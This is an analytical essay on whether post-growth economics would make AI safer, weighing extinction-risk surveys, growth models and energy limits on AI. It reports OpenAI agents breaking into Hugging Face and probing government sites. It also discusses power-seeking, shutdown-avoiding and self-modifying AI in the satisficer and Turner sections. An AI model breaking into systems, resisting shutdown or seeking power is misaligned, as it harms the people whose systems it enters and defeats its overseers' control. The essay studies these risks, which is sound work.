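Herrington explains in *The Limits to Growth model* (2022) that the collapses in World3 would leave later generations much worse off but wouldn't end humanity. In her account of the scenario with doubled resources, human welfare stops improving in about 2030 and collapse begins in about 2040. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines societal collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to perform essential functions, such as providing food, housing and security. Such a collapse wouldn't be an existential catastrophe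 if people rebuilt afterwards.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They wanted research on whether warming could cause a mass extinction of species, how it could kill huge numbers of people, and how vulnerable societies are to chains of events such as a drought that leads to war. They also proposed an assessment that would combine this evidence with evidence on other global dangers.

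Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophic climate outcomes deserve study but thought that science and public debate already gave them too much prominence. They cited RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as one example. Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that the risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

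Both sides may be right. Researchers could overuse an extreme emissions scenario and still study high temperatures too little, since the climate may respond more strongly than expected to moderate emissions. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, concedes that cheap renewable energy has made the worst emissions scenario increasingly unlikely. But he also reports that fewer than 10% of the temperatures mentioned in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports are for warming of 3°C or more, while over 60% of the IPCC authors surveyed expected at least that much warming by 2100.

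The IPCC now thinks that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2.5–4°C, a narrower range than its earlier 1.5–4.5°C. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, says this makes global catastrophe less likely, but adds that thawing permafrost or other feedbacks could still cause more warming.

Kemp says nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could cause human extinction. He sees reasons for concern because changes in climate accompanied all five of Earth's mass extinctions and droughts helped bring down dozens of states. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of trouble, but broke down during a similar one when it was already suffering from war and inequality. This is good evidence that inequality can make ecological stress more dangerous, but weaker evidence about extinction, since millions of Maya people are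 alive today.

Kemp also describes one way humanity might die out. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, partly because AI needed so much energy. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO cools the planet by spraying particles into the upper air. This worsens tensions between societies already full of AI-made disinformation, and a nuclear war follows. The war ends the spraying, so temperatures rise sharply. A modified smallpox virus escapes from an evacuated laboratory, and the survivors can't rebuild industry because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone.

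Such a story can be possible but very improbable. If it had six steps, each with a one-in-four chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of the whole sequence would be about 1 in 4,000. Many other sequences could lead to the same end, so we can learn little about the total risk from this figure. The deaths in Kemp's story could count as the result of climate change, nuclear war or a pandemic, so an estimate of "the risk from climate change" depends on which of these deaths the estimator includes. Kemp concludes that no single hazard is an existential risk and that researchers should estimate the danger of a whole social and economic system.

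### Estimates for AI

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known comparison. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, and at 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and other environmental damage.

Kemp objects that Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe depends on humanity's "potential", which Ord leaves for later generations to work out. He also accuses Ord of answering an easier question, whether climate change could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and of giving too little weight to indirect effects such as war. Counting those effects fully could raise Ord's climate figure substantially, but it would have to be a hundred times larger to match his figure for AI. Kemp's complaint that Ord's precise numbers have little basis applies just as much to the AI figure.

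In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on such questions with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions about politics and economics. They made individual forecasts, then debated them in teams for months and could revise them. The debate barely narrowed the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. At the end, the median AI specialist put it at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

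*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a much larger survey from the autumn of 2023, answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Four questions were about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, according to the *FAQ* by AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, though the question didn't specify AI as the cause.

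| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar from AI | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
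| AI safety and existential risk leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

People who agree about most things can still reach very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong and they multiply the probabilities of each. For example, three forecasters might all see a 90% chance of AI that outperforms people by 2100, but disagree about how likely such an AI is to try to take control and how likely it is to succeed if it tries. A forecaster who puts both chances at 50% gets a total of 22.5%. One who puts both at 20% gets 3.6%, and one who puts both at 6% gets 0.3%. These hypothetical totals span most of the range in the table.

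The outcomes also differ. Permanent disempowerment includes both extinction and futures in which people survive but have lost control, so it must be at least as likely as extinction alone. A question about extinction would miss the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which everyone might live comfortably for a long time.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. Many who lead AI safety organisations took up the work because they thought the danger was large, so a high average among them is unsurprising. The 2023 survey invited a wider range of researchers, but only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".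 AI Impacts replies that the answers were similar across four different wordings. That is a good defence against the charge that one badly phrased question produced the result, but Dietterich objects to the subject of all four.

Wording clearly affected the answers elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. Others, who were asked about machines that could carry out every occupation, gave a 50% chance by 2116. These dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks, but they are almost 70 years apart.

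Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether they were right. Nobody gets this feedback on extinction forecasts, and Kemp points out that even superforecasters have little accuracy beyond about a year. Their record is therefore a poor guide to how reliable their 0.38% estimate is. Specialists know more about AI, but that isn't enough to predict how governments would respond to it.

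These numbers support the view that the danger from AI is too large to dismiss, but they are much weaker evidence for any exact ratio between the dangers from AI and ecological damage. At 5%, the risk from AI would be well above Ord's figure for climate change. At 0.38%, adding a moderate allowance for famine and war to the climate figure could make climate change the larger risk.

### Two timetables

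Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from within a few years to mid-century or later. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in a similar survey a year before, so opinions in the field can change faster than the technology. None of these dates is a forecast of catastrophe, which might come long after AGI or never.

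Ecological change has no single date of arrival. The world is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade. At that rate, it will be less than 0.2°C warmer by 2033 and about 0.6°C warmer by 2050. Damage can become unavoidable long before it appears. Kemp cites an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system that could pass a tipping point, after which change sustains itself. Six of them, including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, are likely to do so at 1.5–2°C of total warming. The ice would then take centuries to melt as a result of decisions made by people alive now.

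The two timetables also depend on each other. Researchers answered the 2023 survey on the assumption that science would continue undisrupted, which excludes the industrial collapse that Nebel and colleagues' model produces before 2030. If there were a 20% chance of a collapse that stopped AI research, the 50% chance of very capable machines by 2047 would fall to 40%. Someone who expects both World3's collapse and AGI by 2033 has to explain how AI laboratories would keep running through the collapse.

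### If AI comes early, and if it comes late

Suppose AGI arrives in 2033. A government that wanted to make AI safer by ending the pursuit of growth would have about seven years to change how companies compete, who owns them and how people earn a living, and other countries would have to do the same. The claim that these problems share a cause could then be true but come too late to be useful, and direct restrictions on dangerous AI would be more urgent.

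Ecological stress in 2033 would also be much like today's, so if it makes AI more dangerous, it has to do so mainly through the kinds of droughts, fires and food prices that governments already face. Researchers could look for that effect now. If they found no measurable effect, that would greatly weaken the argument for joining the two agendas because the problems interact.

Ecological policy would still matter if AGI arrived early. AGI might help engineers replace fossil fuels, or it might speed up consumption, and nobody knows which. The 2033 date is also only a forecast. If a government neglected emissions for ten years because it expected AGI to transform everything, and AGI didn't arrive, the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries.

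If AGI arrives in 2060 instead, the case for treating the problems together becomes much stronger. The planet will be almost a degree warmer than now on present trends, more governments may be struggling with crop failures and migration, and the people overseeing AI will work under worse conditions. Shortages of energy or materials would have had time to affect AI development. Societies would also have more than 30 years to change companies' incentives, long enough for slow reforms to matter. But alignment researchers would have the same 30 years, so the case for specialised technical work improves too.

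How much slow reform would protect against AI therefore depends on how likely it is to be finished before advanced AI arrives. A 20-year programme that began today would finish in 2046. The 2023 survey's main estimate puts the chance that machines will outperform people at every task by then at about a half. The AI safety leaders' estimates imply a higher chance of AGI by then.

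## Whether an economy without growth would build safer AI

Even if a post-growth programme finished in time, it would make AI safer only if the pursuit of growth had been making it dangerous. One way to test this is to look at people who took grave risks for reasons other than growth.

### Profit and security

The US and Soviet governments both developed dangerous weapons without trying to make a profit from them. During the Second World War, the US built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. Physicists on the project considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Their calculations persuaded them that it wouldn't, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979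 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

A participant in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* concluded that fear of conquest can make a country spend money on dangerous technology however rich it is. If so, rivalry between states could produce unsafe AI even in an economy that had given up growth.

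Defenders of the common-cause claim can answer that both governments also pursued growth. Soviet planners set output targets for nearly everything, and both sides saw industrial strength as a source of military power. But states fought wars for thousands of years before anyone measured GDP. North Korea's economy shrank in the 1990s and has grown little since, yet it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Its leaders didn't choose stagnation, so North Korea isn't a fair test of a planned post-growth society, but it shows that a government can prioritize weapons without a growing economy.

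Profit probably matters more for AI than it did for the bomb, because private investors fund most of the leading laboratories and expect a return. If they stopped expecting one, governments would have to pay instead, and fewer organisations could afford to compete. Ending the pursuit of growth might therefore slow AI down even if the military motive remained. But the remaining work would be more secret, and secrecy can hide an accident from people who might have learned from it, as happened with the false story about contaminated meat.

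### What AI companies have done

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary because it needed far more money for computing power than it could raise from donors. In October 2025 it reorganised the subsidiary as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. Outside investors and employees hold most of the shares, but the non-profit kept the power to appoint the board. This is good evidence that a laboratory's need for capital can weaken its original structure, much as Pueyo's account of selection between firms would suggest.

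Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed this policy and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Commercial pressure may explain the change, but a charity or state laboratory that thought its rivals were less careful would also have a reason to continue. The change is therefore better evidence of danger from races between developers than from the pursuit of profit.

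Companies have also paused work that was worth a lot of money to them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

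These pauses are evidence against the simplest form of the common-cause claim, that a company seeking growth will never slow down for safety. But they all followed incidents. A company whose software attacks other businesses can expect lawsuits and new regulation, so pausing also protected the companies' profits. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, and the worst AI dangers may be of that kind.

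### Why an AI that wants "enough" could still be dangerous

O'Neill and colleagues also hope that satisficing would make AI itself safer. Researchers in AI safety had looked at this idea long before, and many were disappointed.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI whose goal is an expected total of at least nine paperclips. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, so it doesn't need to turn the planet into paperclips. But its goal also allows a plan that produces a trillion, and its designers haven't specified how it should choose between acceptable plans.

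Armstrong also argued that such an AI might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser takes the decision with the highest expected score, so its expected score is at least as high as that of a satisficer in the same position. If an AI can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach its target.

One of Armstrong's readers made up an example about Sally, a satisficer on a game show who wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, ten. She would accept the nine because nine is enough, so before the toss she can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. To reach it, she would have to turn herself into a maximiser, who always wants more and so would hold out for ten, raising the expected number to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

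Another reader objected that Armstrong had described the goal badly. If Sally places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth, both strategies are worth 8.5 to her and she has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that this Sally is already a maximiser, one whose score has an upper limit. An AI like this could still cause trouble after making its nine paperclips. It might be 99% sure it had counted correctly and want to be 99.9% sure, then 99.99%. It could keep using resources to recount the paperclips, guard them and stop anyone from interfering.

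Both sides were right about the kind of AI they had in mind. An AI that aims for an average of ten paperclips might accept a one-in-a-million chance of ten million, since that averages ten. An AI that puts a cap on the value of paperclips would refuse this gamble, but might go to extremes to be certain of reaching the cap. Preventing an AI from rewriting itself doesn't solve the problem either, because it could build a separate machine to do the job, and that machine might carry on after the first AI was satisfied.

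O'Neill and colleagues have several goals in mind, which might help. If an AI needs enough food, clean water and housing for everyone, it can't ruin the water supply to grow more food. Armstrong pointed out that two targets can still become one score. If the AI wants at least N₁ of one thing and N₂ of another, it can use:

score = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

U₁ and U₂ are the amounts the AI expects to achieve, and a score of zero or more means it has met both targets. This captures the Doughnut's rule that a surplus of one thing can't make up for a shortage of another. But the score leaves out everything the designers forgot to list. For example, meeting everyone's needs within planetary boundaries would be easier with fewer people. The designers could add a rule against reducing the population, but they would still have to find the other omissions.

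A reader reasonably argued for giving an AI a long list of things to protect. Many things people value depend on one another, so an AI that had to protect hundreds of them would find it hard to destroy something unlisted without damaging something listed. The Doughnut may therefore be a safer goal than GDP, but nobody has shown that any list is long enough to be safe.

### Power under many decision rules

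The argument Rollo borrowed from AI safety, that survival and resources help with almost any goal, has a mathematical version. Alexander Turner and his colleagues first proved it for agents that make perfect decisions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to many agents whose decisions are imperfect.

A decision-maker is "retargetable" if changing its goal can change which outcome it brings about. Suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among five others. The six outcomes get the scores 1 to 6 in a random order. A maximiser lets people switch it off only if that outcome gets the 6, which happens one time in six. A satisficer that accepts any score of 4 or more picks at random from the three acceptable outcomes. Being switched off is acceptable half the time, and the satisficer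 then picks it one time in three, so it also lets people switch it off one time in six.

The satisficer does no better because five of the six outcomes require it to stay on, and lowering its standards doesn't change that. The result wouldn't apply to an agent that always let people switch it off, whatever its goal, because such an agent isn't retargetable. This suggests designers should limit an AI's power directly rather than rely on modest goals to limit it.

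The result is limited because it is based on a count of possible goals, whereas engineers choose goals on purpose and might choose a rare safe one. "Power" can also mean little more than staying switched on. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the prediction to trained systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward used in their training. It is unclear how far this is true of today's language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and many kinds of feedback. The proofs therefore show that satisficing doesn't guarantee safety, but we can't use them to predict how a language model would behave if asked to aim for enough.

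### Safer ways to stop short of the maximum

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed an alternative to the maximiser called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A maximiser searches for the most profitable plan, however strange. A quantilizer starts with a range of reasonably safe plans, such as those a human trader might choose, and picks one at random from the most profitable 1%.

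Because the quantilizer picks from the top 1% of plans, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was among the human traders. If one in a million of their plans would cause a crash, the quantilizer's risk is at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. A maximiser would choose that plan every time if it were the most profitable. But if a quantilizer made 10,000 separate decisions at this maximum risk, the chance of at least one crash would be about 63%. The limit on its risk would also be higher if more of the traders' original plans would cause a crash.

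Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) found that quantilizers have the best guaranteed performance when people provide good enough examples and the AI's measure of success is too generous. When the measure is too harsh, either copying people or ordinary optimisation does better.

Other researchers have tried to give AI an exact target. In *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, the simplest agent tries to make the expected value of something equal to a chosen number. If one plan yields eight paperclips and another ten, it can reach an expected nine by choosing each half the time. Overshooting counts as a failure, unlike in Armstrong's example. Such a target can usually be hit in many ways, which leaves room to choose the safer ones.

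These designs make satisficing more promising than Armstrong's argument suggests, and any economy could use them. A growing economy could require companies to adopt them, and engineers in a post-growth economy would still have to decide which plans are safe enough to choose from.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Many economists who study growth and existential risk reach almost the opposite conclusion from the post-growth writers. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", with technology powerful enough to destroy it but too little wealth to pay for adequate protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) developed this into a new model in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

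One argument for faster growth starts with technologies that are dangerous because they exist, such as nuclear weapons. As with Bostrom's sustainable trajectory, survival depends on getting past the dangerous stage rather than stopping there. If the risk is 0.1% a year, getting through that stage in 50 years instead of 100 cuts the total risk from about 9.5% to 4.9%, but only if a safer stage follows.

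Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect one. In their model, a society can consume everything its technology lets it produce or give up some consumption to reduce risk. The yearly risk is:

δ = k·A^α·x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential output that people consume, and k is a constant. In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume everything, the risk doubles. If people instead keep their consumption where it was, x falls to 1/2 and the risk falls to 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of what it was.

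Poor people need the extra output, so they have good reason to consume it. As they get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they eventually prefer to spend on safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Survival is possible in the long run only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough.

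In an illustrative example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now and then declines, which gives humanity roughly a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, this chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. So even when faster growth improves the odds of survival in the model, a modest acceleration improves them only slightly.

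The same model contains the best argument for a post-growth society. People put more into safety if they care more about the future, and in the model a society that halved the rate at which it discounts the future could get about as much extra protection as one that doubled its technology. Post-growth economists want this kind of change in priorities. Wealth makes safety an easier choice for people whose values stay the same, but nothing in the equations requires people to become rich before their values change.

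### When stopping is safer

AI fits the model less well than nuclear weapons do. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so much of the danger would come from building one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and they agree that complete stagnation is safest when all the risk is transition risk.

Slowing down without stopping may not reduce the total risk. Suppose companies will eventually run the same dangerous experiments at any pace. If they work twice as fast and the yearly risk doubles, the total risk stays the same, because the danger lasts half as long. If the yearly risk quadruples because nobody has time to check the results, the total doubles. If it rises by only 40%, the total falls to 70% of what it was. The effect of speed therefore depends on how much worse companies' precautions become when they hurry, which researchers could study in laboratories now.

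The argument for growth also assumes that someone spends the extra wealth sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the best possible policy in part of their model and warn that bad policy could cancel or reverse the benefit. They also consider faster progress in technology as a whole, which is quite different from racing ahead with AI while research on controlling it stays the same. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that people might lock in an AI's values before they understand how dangerous consumption is, and then nobody would buy the safety measures. A lack of coordination could also prevent this spending on safety, and companies and states in a race find it especially hard to coordinate.

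Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim in a 2025 version of their paper that, once risky technologies exist, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive". In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They don't oppose such regulation or apply their claim to every technology. A government could follow their advice by banning the most dangerous AI research while pursuing growth in other ways.

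### The gamble a stagnant society might take

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for AI that raises economic growth. The answer depends on what people would have without AI, so his equations can also show how a society without growth might weigh that risk.

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. On this scale, a year at today's level of consumption is worth 6. He must also assume how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with γ. If γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter of what it was, and the value of a year stays below 7 however much people consume.

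Jones discounts future years at an effective rate of 2%, to allow for impatience, births and deaths. If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of the whole future is:

U = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

Jones supposes that consumption grows by 10% a year with AI, which makes the future worth 341.7, and by 2% without it, which makes the future worth 325. A society should accept AI if the chance of survival times 341.7 is greater than 325, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If the economy wouldn't grow at all without AI, the future without it is worth 300, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 12.2%.

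The table repeats this calculation for higher values of γ. Jones gives the 4.9% and 1.9% figures, and the rest come from putting other values into his equation.

| Value of γ | Acceptable risk if the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year | Acceptable risk if it would otherwise not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 5.0% |

People in a stagnant economy have more to gain from AI, so at any given γ they should accept more risk. This counts against the view that an end to growth would make people more careful. A post-growth economist could answer that people in such a society would want extra consumption less, so a higher γ would describe them better. A higher γ does make them more cautious, but it has to rise from 2 to about 4 before the stagnant society is as cautious as the growing one. If people wanted no extra consumption at all, they would accept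 no risk for it.

People in a post-growth society might still want longer, healthier lives even if they don't care about GDP, so medical research could tempt them to build dangerous AI. Jones finds that if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk in a growing economy with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

Jones doesn't claim that these are the right numbers, and several of his assumptions make the gamble look better than it is. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many people think the chance of extinction is worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Most importantly, he calculates what would be best for society as a whole, but companies make the decisions about AI, and they may collect the gains while everyone else bears most of the risk.

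### Naudé's objection

The economist Wim Naudé fears that people in a shrinking economy would fight over what was left. In *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* (2023), he argues that Western countries have already experienced a mild form of this. Growth has slowed since the middle of the twentieth century, and the share of entrepreneurs in the US working population fell from 7.8% in 1985 to 3.9% in 2014. Researchers also produce much less per hour of work than they did in the 1930s.

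If an economy grows from 100 to 102, two groups that share it equally can each gain 1, but if it stays at 100, one group can gain only if the other loses. Naudé calls this a zero-sum society and blames it for trade wars, hostility to migrants and companies that put more effort into keeping out competitors than into new products. The share of Americans who trust their government fell from 77% in 1964 to 17% in 2019. If Naudé is right, a planned reduction in GDP could make governments trust one another less, which would make an agreement on AI harder to reach. It could also leave them less money for safety research.

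Naudé accepts that economies haven't decoupled growth from material use. In *Melancholy Hues*, a companion paper from the same year, he concludes that neither green growth nor degrowth will stop overshoot. He thinks societies should prepare for a collapse and try to limit the harm.

Post-growth advocates reply that an economy that needs growth and fails to get it differs from one designed to do without it. Slow growth brings unemployment and unpaid debts in the first kind, while the second would protect people from those effects through a job guarantee, shorter working hours and redistribution. The distinction is fair, but nobody has run a modern economy of the second kind, so Naudé's critics can't point to one that stayed peaceful.

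His evidence also supports less than his title claims. Western economies have mostly grown more slowly, not shrunk, and Americans had other reasons to lose trust in their government after 1964, including the Vietnam War and Watergate. Conflict over income also needn't prevent agreement about survival, since both sides gain if neither builds an AI that kills everyone. In 1987, when the Soviet economy was stagnating, Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty with the United States to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles, partly because he wanted to spend less on weapons. However, the Soviet Union continued its secret biological weapons programme.

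If Naudé is right about the West, the common-cause claim has another problem. The race to build advanced AI began in the slow-growing economies he complains about, and Hagens suspects that governments support the race because they are desperate for growth. An economy can stop growing while its leaders want growth more than ever, and that could be more dangerous than either steady growth or a society that no longer wants growth.

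## Whether resource limits restrain AI or AI strains them

Physical shortages could hold AI back even if nobody gave up the pursuit of growth. Harvey, whose book Rollo cites, hopes shortages will stop technology leaders in time. Hagens worries that AI will instead help people use up energy and materials faster. Both could be right, because AI could add to overshoot for years before a shortage slowed it down.

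### Electricity, water and materials

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world total. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), Spencer and Singh (2026) expect this to reach about 950 TWh, or 3%, in 2030. These totals include older uses such as email and video streaming, but electricity use by centres built mainly for AI is growing much faster. It rose by 50% in 2025 and should more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. Forecasts for 2035 vary widely, from about 940 to 1,640 TWh for all data centres.

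Developers now plan single data centres with a capacity of a gigawatt (GW) or more, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A 1 GW site would add almost 1% to the world's 2025 data-centre capacity of 114 GW. Companies have proposed almost 10 GW in the Middle East, where existing data centres total about 0.4 GW. Most of these giant projects are at an early stage, and a single cancellation could change the forecast for a whole region.

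AI also needs water and materials. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's data centres consumed 16 billion litres of water in 2021 and 28 billion in 2023. A single chip factory can use 37 million litres of specially purified water a day. Making the chips accounted for 22% of the carbon footprint of training BLOOM, an earlier language model.

Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but water shortages are local. Google planned a data centre in Uruguay during a drought, and it was expected to use enough water to supply 55,000 people. Data centres' worldwide water use can therefore look small while a particular town or river is under severe strain.

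### Why companies can't build faster

Spencer and Singh describe long waits for the things a new data centre needs.

| What builders need | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| A connection to the electricity grid | 5–10 years in many places |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 |

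Some American data-centre developers plan to burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. But a reliable supply requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, and turbines are scarce.

The memory shortage is the kind of problem Nordhaus expected markets to solve. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers are rushing to build factories, which take about two years to open. Meanwhile, they can make enough memory for about 25 GW of AI servers a year, close to the rate of construction in the IEA's main forecast. The shortage therefore makes faster growth than that unlikely, but data centres could still double their electricity use by 2030.

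Such shortages slow construction, whereas depletion ends growth in World3's standard run. Helium is one resource whose depletion might limit AI. Chip factories use it to cool their equipment, and no substitute works as well, so it could meet Nordhaus's first "lethal condition", that production requires an exhaustible resource. In 2026, war in the Middle East damaged plants and shipping routes, disrupting supplies from Qatar, which had produced about a third of the world's helium. Depletion didn't cause this shortage, and chipmakers turned to their stocks and to other suppliers.

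Money could run short before energy does. The IEA's forecast implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. If investors lost confidence, construction could slow sharply even if electricity were plentiful.

Even a general energy shortage might not leave AI laboratories short of power. If world electricity production fell by a tenth, the remainder would still be more than 50 times what data centres use today. The laboratories' supply would depend on who could pay the most and whom governments chose to protect.

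### What a fixed energy supply would do

AI systems would keep improving even if developers could never use more energy than they do now, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this gain at roughly two to six times a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to 60 times, and warns that a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as the gains accumulate.

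If efficiency triples, a developer can do with the same machines what used to take three times as many. Researchers call computing power adjusted for efficiency "effective compute". If efficiency tripled every year while energy stayed fixed, effective compute would grow 243-fold (3⁵) in five years.

Without the cap, the compute used to train the largest models would also keep growing. It has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and reach 243 times today's level in about two years, about three years sooner than with the cap. With the cap, developers would need a little over twelve years to reach a level they would otherwise reach in five.

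An energy cap delays an AI capability more than it prevents it, and the length of the delay depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after five years | Time to reach 243 times today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8 times | 13.5 years |
| 2 times | 32 times | 8 years |
| 3 times | 243 times | 5 years |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 3 years |

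Nobody knows precisely how much AI models improve each year with the same training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its scale of ability.

The example leaves out better chips. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 30–40% a year. At 35% a year, five years of improvement would multiply the 243-fold gain by about 4.5, to nearly 1,100-fold. The example also assumes that a model's abilities depend only on effective compute, and that researchers would keep making discoveries at the same pace without more computing power for their experiments.

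A further assumption is that efficiency gains don't depend on the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period in small models and found that, together, they improved efficiency less than tenfold.

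They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at different sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute the LSTM needed to reach a modest standard of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one, which takes more compute with either design. The transformer's advantage therefore grew as developers trained larger models, so some of what looked like yearly progress in algorithms came from using more compute.

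Under an energy cap, the gains from old inventions would mostly stop growing, and developers would depend on new inventions and better chips. The first two rows of the table may then be more realistic than the third. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. Another invention as important as the transformer could also end the delay early.

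A cap on total energy might not stop a company from training a particular dangerous model, because the company could switch off other services to free up the power. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 27 megawatts at its peak. That is less than one part in 4,000 of the world's data-centre capacity in 2025, and a training run 100 times larger would still need only about 2.4% of that capacity.

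Tighter resource limits would leave less energy to run copies of an AI model. This would give some protection against the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, since replacing most workers would take a great many copies. It would give much less protection against a terrorist who needed only one copy to help design a pathogen.

### AI's effect on energy use elsewhere

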